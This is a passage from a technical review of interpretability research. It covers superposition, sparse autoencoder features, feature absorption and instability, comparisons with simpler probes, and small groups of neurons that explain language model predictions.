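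The team then examined four families of language models, treating each token (a word or word fragment) as one feature. A vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, while the vectors representing them have at most a few thousand dimensions. The squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Apart from a component that doesn't depend on model size, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

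The match is encouraging, but directions chosen at random also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that part of the result doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. Because 50,000 vectors cannot all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, some had to overlap unless the models ignored most of their vocabulary. The models didn't ignore it, which is evidence of superposition, but for tokens at the output rather than for concepts such as "cat" in the middle of a network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate layers contribute to the loss in ways their theory doesn't cover.

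*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument by combining existing results from mathematics and neuroscience. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify things recovers the features that produced its data "up to linear mixing", which means that the features are in the layer's activations, but any unit may hold a weighted mixture of them. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, then gives the conditions under which the features can be unmixed.

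This theory gives no reason to expect a unit that represents only cats, but it doesn't rule one out, because a single feature can have all the weight in a unit's mixture. It also leaves the practical problem of finding the directions that represent features when nobody knows the network's features in advance.

### Codes that are not directions

The assumption that features are linear has drawn the most direct criticism. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that features overlap not only because room is limited. On this view, a neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the combination, such as "fashionable".

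Claflin tested this on the middle layer of a language model with 3 billion weights. He first approximated the layer's activations with weighted sums of a limited number of features. He then tried to predict the remaining error from the same features, using both further weighted sums and products of pairs of features. A purely linear account leaves out these products because they depend on two features being active together.

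The second stage reduced the error by 23 per cent, but the weighted sums supplied 95.5 per cent of that correction and the products only 4.5 per cent. When Claflin trained both stages together, the weighted sums reduced the approximation's distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and adding the products raised this to 51.9 per cent. Much of the improvement may come from linear features that the first stage missed, as Claflin partly concedes.

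He also found that changing one "integration feature" affected formal and emotional words in a way that wasn't the sum of two separate effects. But he had picked that feature from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same contrast, and the main result was only modestly significant (p = 0.027). The study covers one layer of one model, and its figures suggest that a linear description captures most of what the added stage could explain.

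In other exceptions, concepts still share dimensions, but a concept doesn't have a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a concept takes up several dimensions, or in which a quantity follows a curve. For example, a network could place the twelve months around a circle, so that December is next to January. The circle needs two dimensions, and no single direction represents "month", because moving along any one direction brings some months closer and takes others further away. A search that assumes one direction per concept might report this single structure as several separate features. Nobody yet knows how common such structures are.

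## Features as directions: what sparse autoencoders find

Researchers who suspect that a layer stores more features than it has units need a way to find the features' directions without knowing in advance what the features are. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained on another network's activation vectors. An SAE rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary, whose entries are called dictionary features. Researchers disagree about how closely these entries match the features that the original network uses, so they also disagree about whether finding a "cat" entry means finding where the original network represents the concept of a cat.

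### How the method works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. From an activation vector x, the encoder computes one activation for each dictionary feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by that activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

x′ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these weights to make a loss as small as possible on average over a very large number of activation vectors. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one:

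L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, which would not make the code sparser.

The penalty can separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. In the earlier example, a layer has a unit shared by cats and cars, a fur unit and a wheel unit, and a cat gives (6, 4, 0) while a car gives (6, 0, 4). A dictionary with one feature per unit reconstructs both perfectly, but each picture activates two features, at 6 and 4, so the penalty is 10 (with λ = 1). A dictionary with one feature for cats and one for cars needs only one active feature per picture. Its activation equals the length of the vector, 7.21, so the penalty is also 7.21. Training therefore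 favours the second dictionary, although the loss has no term for cats or cars.

The encoder has to detect the cat feature without responding to cars. It can add the shared unit to the fur unit, subtract twice the wheel unit and multiply the result by 0.72, which gives 7.21 for the cat and zero for the car. The decoder multiplies the cat direction, (0.83, 0.55, 0), by 7.21 and gets back (6, 4, 0). The encoder's weights differ from the cat direction because they include a negative weight on the wheel unit, where the direction has zero. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats a feature as a pair consisting of encoder weights that determine when it is active and a decoder direction that determines what it adds to the network.

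To steer a feature to a target activation t, researchers add (t − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation vector and let the rest of the network run. Setting t to zero ablates the feature. In the earlier example, raising the cat feature from zero to 7.21 while the picture shows a car changes the layer's vector to (12, 4, 4). The cat and car detectors in the next layer then both output 8, so the evidence for each is equally strong.

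### How far the 2012 network resembles an SAE

Google's 2012 network was also a sparse autoencoder, with a loss that combined a reconstruction error with a penalty on activity. Le and colleagues built on sparse coding, a method from the 1990s that describes each image with a few active elements. When trained on natural images, sparse coding produces edge detectors similar to some cells in the visual cortex. Today's SAEs belong to the same family. The cat neuron was therefore closer to a feature in an SAE's dictionary than to a neuron in an ordinary classifier. The team found it by running labelled pictures through the trained network, much as someone might search an SAE's dictionary now.

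The 2012 autoencoder learned from images, whereas a modern SAE learns from the activations of a network that has already been trained. The SAE never receives that network's output during training, so *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the output as an independent check. If a feature that is active on Arabic text also makes the network more likely to predict Arabic text, the SAE's loss alone cannot have produced the match. Nobody could check the cat neuron this way, because it was at the top of its network and nothing used its activation. The upper two stages of the 2012 network did take activations as input, but the team trained all three stages together, so those activations did not come from a network already trained for another task.

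The penalties also differ. The 2012 penalty applied to groups of filters, which encouraged one unit to cover a family of related patterns. An SAE penalizes each feature individually, and a large dictionary can give closely related patterns separate entries.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to get neurons with single meanings directly, by putting a sparsity penalty on the language model itself. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron is on for only one context, the network predicts that context's word perfectly and gives the other three words equal probability in the remaining contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts,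 the network always splits the probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, even though there is no superposition.

This argument applies to the prediction loss used by language models. The 2012 network and modern SAEs use squared error instead, and there a unit with one meaning may do as well as one with several meanings, or better. So the cat neuron is some evidence about what sparse reconstruction produces from video frames, but it is a poor guide to the neurons of a language model, even one with very sparse activity.

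### Features and neurons in a small language model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which was small enough to examine closely. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the model's training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was active. The share was 98 per cent for activations above 5 and only 25 per cent when the feature was barely active. Anyone who looked only at single neurons would have missed this feature, because its direction gave 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the neuron whose activations matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

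To compare features and neurons more generally, one member of the team rated how interpretable 162 of them were, without being told which were which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, so a neuron could not score well on its strongest examples alone, as the "song meaning" neuron in BERT would have done. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could form no hypothesis, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He was one of the paper's authors, though, and features may look different enough from neurons for him to have guessed which he was rating. The gap was smaller in an automated comparison, in which a language model used descriptions of features and neurons to tell the words they made more likely from random words. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, against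 50 per cent for guessing.

The features were also more reproducible than the neurons. The team trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and trained a separate SAE on its activations. The median correlation between each feature's activations and those of the most similar feature from the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

SAEs have separated polysemantic units in image classifiers too. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of the network that contains the cat-and-car unit. The SAEs decomposed some polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings. The learned features also included curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover. The study did not examine the cat-and-car unit, which is in a later layer.

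### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that could also process images. They trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the vector that the model passes between layers halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

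The most famous of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the team gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is better evidence of abstraction than the CLIP units provided, because Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

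The team then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal activation. When asked about its physical form, the steered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and according to Anthropic it mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question. The experiment shows that this direction can push the model's output towards the bridge. It is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because the rest of the network had never processed an activation that large.

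Ablating features at their normal strength is a better test of how the model ordinarily uses them. The team gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and measured how each active feature affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" to describe how John feels. Of the two features with the largest effects, one responds when people express a need for solitude and the other responds to expressions of sadness. The sadness feature was already active on "John feels", before the model produced the answer.

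In another post, Anthropic described the bridge feature as a "specific combination of neurons". This is loose, because the coordinates of the vector passed between layers are not the MLP neurons that people usually mean. But that vector includes the outputs of all earlier MLP layers, so a dictionary feature could in principle copy a single neuron in one of those layers.

Templeton and colleagues correlated a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. One critic, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, called the correlations "remarkably high". A reader of the post pointed out in a comment that the other 18 per cent of features must each have a correlation above 0.3 with at least one neuron.

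A neuron can be closely linked to a feature even if their correlation is only about 0.3. Suppose each is either on or off, the feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, and the neuron is active on all of those tokens and on nine times as many others. The neuron never misses the feature, but their correlation is only 0.31 because nine-tenths of the neuron's responses are to something else. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that few of these features had a selective neuron, but polysemantic neurons could still carry much of the information.

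### One cat feature or many

The number of "cat" features a model appears to have depends on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary of 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had one for San Francisco. The next size up had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. A small dictionary might likewise have a single feature for cats, and a larger one might have separate features for Siamese cats, kittens, cats at the vet and cats in cartoons.

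Splitting can reveal distinctions that nobody was looking for. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but Bricken and colleagues found that it responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, many of them close together, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes it. If so, "cat" could be one entry in the summary and a cluster of entries in the full set, and choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it seems. The clusters don't form a tree, though, because features from one dictionary can merge as well as split in the next.

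Some of the variety may lie in the descriptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, grouped 36,864 features from a small model by the wording of their automatic descriptions. Many features in one group had almost the same description, which mentioned arrows, bullets and other symbols that mark menus or lists. These features may differ in ways the descriptions miss, or they may be near duplicates.

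Other concepts have no entry at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Among animals, foods, cities and chemical elements, how often a concept appeared largely determined whether it had a feature. A concept had an even chance of having one if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of working features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million, since 65 per cent of its entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Cats are mentioned much more often than that, but a rare breed might not be.

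A concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary may still be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Such a combination is also a distributed code, but with dictionary features instead of units.

### A cat feature that misses some cats

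Templeton and colleagues found it easier to check that a feature was active only when its concept was present than that it was active every time the concept was present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that features are often inactive on some examples of their concept, and that the sparsity penalty causes this.

Suppose a network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the cat is a Siamese, so that a Siamese gives (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could learn a "cat" feature and a "Siamese" feature that are both active for a Siamese, with a sparsity penalty of 2. But the SAE can instead give the Siamese feature the direction (0.71, 0.71), which includes the cat part, and leave the cat feature at zero for a Siamese. This lowers the penalty to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The Siamese feature has absorbed part of the cat feature,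 which now responds to all cats except Siamese.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent. But when one feature could be active only together with a more general one, the general feature's entry stopped responding in exactly the cases where both were active.

They then looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the concept because the right answer is always clear. One dictionary feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short", while a separate feature for "short" did. The "short" feature's direction was only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation was about five times as high as the first feature's on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short"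 feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before ablating it.

The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and changing the dictionary size or penalty strength did not eliminate it. Sparser dictionaries tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, like the hypothetical Siamese unit in the discussion of selectivity. Ablating an absorbed "cat" feature would leave the model's treatment of Siamese cats intact, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use a general concept of a cat for them.

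### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary listed the features that a network uses, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the SAE's random starting weights. When they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared in both runs. They found the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE. It was worse in a newer type of SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the highest activations, than in the type that uses a ReLU and a penalty. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

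This seems to conflict with the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found between features in two separately trained transformers, but differences in method may explain why. They used a much smaller model and a far smaller dictionary. They also scored each feature by its correlation with its best match, however weak, and half of the features still scored below 0.72.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. Most of the autoencoder's success at reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions came from the features that reappeared. The others had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of spelling or form.

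Gerasimov and colleagues report that even the unstable features were not just noise and often reflected small subspaces shared between runs. Suppose two related features vary within a plane. One run may describe that plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature from the first run has a close match in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. By analogy, several runs could identify the same part of the activation space as related to cats but divide it into different features.

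Dictionaries also leave out part of each activation vector. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The penalty causes some of this loss, because it pushes the SAE to set each activation a little too low. With λ at 0.1, for example, the best activation for a vector of length 1 that lies exactly along a feature's direction is 0.95. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with the SAE's output, their model lost 21 per cent of the benefit that the MLP layer gave to its predictions. A dictionary with 131,072 features cut this to 5.5 per cent. They warned against reading too much into such figures, since the unexplained part may consist of a very large number of rare features.

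### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An SAE will find structure in a network's activations even when that structure comes from the text and not from what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their trained transformer and training an SAE on the resulting activations. That SAE had many features for single words or word fragments, and others that they could not sensibly interpret.

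Heap and colleagues (2025) reported a more worrying result in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used automatic descriptions and scores instead of judging features by eye, and the features of random transformers scored about as well as those of trained ones. The two findings can be reconciled, because a random network still gives the word "cat" a different vector from every other word, and its layers preserve enough of the difference for an SAE to detect. The description "the word cat" then predicts the resulting feature's activations very well, so a high score for a "cat" feature is no evidence that the network has learned anything about cats.

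This objection does not apply to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because a network with random weights would not connect the bridge's name in Greek with a photograph of it. Steering such a network along the feature's direction would also not change its output in a sensible way.

Liu and Deng examined what features do by comparing their weights with the vectors for words at the model's input and output. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features favoured a group of closely related output words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen", though this figure depends on thresholds they chose after inspecting examples. When they ablated features of this kind, the model's score for the word each feature favoured most changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same strength. Some difference was expected because they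 had selected features that pointed towards particular words, but the result confirms that the model's output depends on these features.

In Llama 3.1 8B, features that matched input words were common in early layers, and features that matched output words were common in late layers. A "cat" feature could therefore mean that the current word is "cat" or that the next word probably will be, and the texts that activate it may not show which.

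### Comparisons with simpler methods

Someone with labelled examples can find a direction for "cat" without a dictionary. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation vector for other things from the average for cats. For the layer with the shared unit, comparing cats with cars gives (6, 4, 0) − (6, 0, 4) = (0, 4, −4). The shared unit drops out because this method finds what distinguishes cats from the chosen comparison. The same unit has the largest weight in the dictionary's cat direction because the dictionary finds what rebuilds the activations when a cat is present.

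Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. Difference-in-means was among the best ways of detecting a concept in text, and SAE features were not competitive. SAEs did not do well at steering either, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs in difficult conditions chosen to favour them, such as very few labelled examples or many wrong labels. Classifiers that used SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Chanin and colleagues also found that no SAE feature recognised first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on the activations.

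Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests start with concepts people have already named, while a dictionary is mainly useful for finding unnamed ones. For example, nobody would have collected labelled examples of base64 strings that happen to contain readable text. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a tool for exploration, but it doesn't help much with "cat", for which labels are plentiful. On the evidence so far, a direction found with labels is likely to detect cats better than the dictionary entry with "cat" in its description.

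### Concepts as shapes

All of these methods look for one direction per concept, but that may not be enough to represent how concepts relate to each other. Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms the corners of a simplex, a shape that generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. They also propose that the difference between the vectors for a general concept and a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector.

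Three dimensions are enough for an example:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0) |
| mammal | (1, 1, 0) |
| bird | (1, −0.5, 0.87) |
| fish | (1, −0.5, −0.87) |

The vectors for the three kinds of animal form a triangle, and all have 1 in the first position. Replacing "mammal" with "bird" moves the vector to another corner of the triangle without changing how strongly it represents "animal". Park and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in Gemma and Llama models for hundreds of concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They studied the vectors that represent words at the model's output, so the result does not show that the middle layers have the same geometry.

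This changes how absorption can be interpreted. If the vector for a specific concept normally includes the vector for the general one, then the direction (0.71, 0.71) for "Siamese" is expected, and it would be a mistake to assume that a separate "cat" feature must also be active. On this view, "cat" has its own vector, which includes the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" and is part of the vector for every breed.

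In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found concepts that no single direction can represent. They grouped similar SAE features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. The days of the week lay around a circle, as did the months of the year. A network could therefore work out what day comes two days after Monday by moving two-sevenths of the way around the circle. To test whether models use the circle for such questions, they changed the position on it inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the answers changed accordingly. Cats have no obvious cyclic order, so there is little reason to expect models to represent "cat" as a circle.

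Some methods from 2026 describe a whole activation vector in words instead of using a dictionary. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to write an English description of the vector and another to try to rebuild the vector from the description alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the score for a description is −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors, so a perfect match scores zero. Descriptions can reveal information that a model does not give when asked. In one test from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Under almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its activations than with the essays themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify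 Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can pick out a state correctly and still be wrong about what the state is. For example, the vector behind the description "the model believes it is being tested" might only encode that the prompt looks artificial. A description that mentions a cat could be wrong in the same way, and it would not show which direction, if any, represents the cat.

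## Sparse groups of neurons: between one unit and the whole layer

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer with a new set of units that researchers must first train. In 2026 several teams instead asked whether a handful of the layer's ordinary neurons could together account for a particular prediction. A concept stored this way would be in a sparse distributed code, which means it would have no neuron to itself but wouldn't take up the whole layer.

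A computation is neuron-sparse if a small set of neurons is both necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction within specified layers. To test sufficiency, researchers remove only the other MLP neurons in those layers. Attention and the remaining layers keep running, so six neurons can count as sufficient even when the rest of the model performs most of the computation.

### Scoring a circuit

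A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two standard measures to score circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both are calculated from a number, m, that tracks the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, for example "are" minus "is" after "The parents".

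faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(everything) − m(nothing))

"Circuit only" means that the researchers fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and "nothing" means that they fixed every neuron in this way. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron fixed, 4.6 with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed, and 1.4 with only the circuit fixed. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

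The second measure, completeness, detects backup units. In the earlier example of two identical cat units and a threshold of 0.5, either unit alone is a faithful circuit for "cat". But it has the worst possible completeness, because the network can still use the other unit to detect cats when the first is removed.

### Agreement, and the capital of Texas

To choose the neurons for a circuit, Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying the difference between its activations on a pair of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by the rate at which m changes with its activation. For example, a neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a rate of 0.5 scores 1. For each of four sentence patterns, they built a circuit from the neurons that scored highest on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs.

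Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, a smaller vector in which the neurons' activations are already mixed. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. The team attributes this to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

The neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features until the team changed how it estimated the rate. The new method treats each nonlinearity as a straight line that matches the model on the given input, though the final tests use the original model. With this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of neurons were then about as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. This is a strong result for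 the neurons, but agreement is a narrow part of grammar, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their second case involves something closer to a concept such as "cat". To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The team then picked out by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

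The neurons in these groups are less specific than the group names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". If these descriptions are right, neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and the model must identify the city from the two together, plus any contribution from other neurons.

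The groups had effects that fit their names. The team multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states instead. They chose a single factor for each group, so the experiment shows how the neurons can affect the output more clearly than how much the model normally relies on them.

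The team took one neuron from the "say a capital" group, in layer 23 of 32, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions like the one about Dallas. In most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". So an ordinary neuron can control a recognisable step in the model's reasoning. But that step, "answer with a capital", concerns what to output next. A separate group of six neurons represented the idea of a capital city.

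### Groups that recur over millions of prompts

Arora and colleagues began with tasks that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the other direction, looking for neurons that keep turning up together and only then asking what they do. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt they estimated how much every MLP neuron influenced the model's top prediction for the next token:

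influence = |h × ∂(log p)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and p is the probability of the predicted token. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared on the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities. Because no single level of detail suited every group, they ran the algorithm at six levels. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were influential on almost any topic.

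Shilov and colleagues checked the influence score against 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already identified in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). These neurons, in layer 18 of the same model, carry out base-10 addition. The model reuses this mechanism for questions about hours, months and weekdays, so working out what month comes four months after October would involve something like 10 + 4. The neurons fall into groups by the period at which their responses repeat. A neuron with a period of 10 would respond similarly to 3, 13 and 23. Shilov and colleagues recovered 17 of the 28 among the 40 neurons with the highest average influence on plain sums. For weekdays, they recovered 14 of the 15 neurons on the corresponding list.

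The team tested communities of up to 128 neurons on another 10 million prompts. To explain a prompt, a community has to pass three tests in the same set of layers. Removing it must change the prediction a lot, and so must removing the layers' other MLP neurons along with it. Keeping only the community must change the prediction very little. Without the second test, any community would look sufficient in layers that didn't matter. (The last two tests leave the "always on" neurons in place.)

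Shilov and colleagues measured change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Their threshold for a large change was 0.7, and their limit for a small one was 0.2. If the intact model is certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 means that the word's probability has dropped to about half, and 0.2 means it has dropped to about 82 per cent.

#### Six neurons for "an"

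Their main example is a group of six neurons, in six different layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the team kept the six and four "always on" neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

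The group is also specific to prompts ending in "an", which made up 99.7 per cent of the 20,339 prompts that the full community explained in the large test. But the six neurons don't supply the meaning of the next word. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential". Without the group, it predicts "crucial", which means much the same but starts with a consonant, so the idea of importance is represented somewhere else.

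No single neuron in the group is necessary. The team tested all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six neurons on 100 prompts, after removing the other ordinary neurons in those layers.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer 14 neuron and the layer 5 neuron | 0.07 |
| All but those two | 0.65 |
| The layer 14 neuron alone | 0.68 |
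| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron can do most of the group's work alone, but removing it barely affects the group's performance. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. Removing one neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

#### How much the groups explain

Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. The figure falls to 8.7 per cent if one community has to explain four layers at once, and to 3.3 per cent if it has to explain twelve. When communities are limited to 16 neurons, the figure for at least one layer is still 6.7 per cent.

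For comparison, the team randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer. In a smaller run, the shuffled groups explained 2.9 per cent of prompts, against 9.9 per cent for the real ones. This is a demanding baseline because the shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons in different combinations. They achieved nearly a third of the real groups' coverage, perhaps because one strong neuron is sometimes enough for a single layer.

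A language model classified 5,281 of the communities found at one level of detail according to what they do. The first column of figures gives each type's share of the prompts that these communities explained, and the second gives its share of the communities.

| Type of behaviour | Explained prompts | Communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
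| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing part of a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Looking up or calculating an answer | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Any group that represents something like "cat" would most likely be in the "topic" row, whose examples include football and abstract algebra. Topic groups account for 3.0 per cent of the explained prompts, and under 6 per cent of all prompts are explained at this level of detail, so topic groups explain fewer than 1 in 500 prompts. These groups make a subject's vocabulary more likely, which isn't quite the same as representing the subject. Most of the evidence for neuron-sparse computation concerns phrases, punctuation and grammar.

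The method is also unlikely to find a group that recognises cats, because it examines only the last token of each prompt and influence on the next token. In "The cat, which had been asleep all afternoon, suddenly", the neurons that respond to "cat" may act at the second word, which the method doesn't examine. Shilov and colleagues warn that failing to find a community doesn't show that a behaviour lacks one, and that frequent behaviours are easier to discover. They suggest that a model may dedicate a few neurons to a task that comes up constantly and needs an exact answer. Predicting "an" fits that description much better than recognising cats does.

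### The cat-and-car unit reread

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car unit the standard example of polysemanticity. In October 2026, while at the AI company Goodfire, where Shilov and colleagues also did their work, he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and most of the field had misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks that cat faces and the fronts of cars activate the unit because both have a V-shaped contour. The unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

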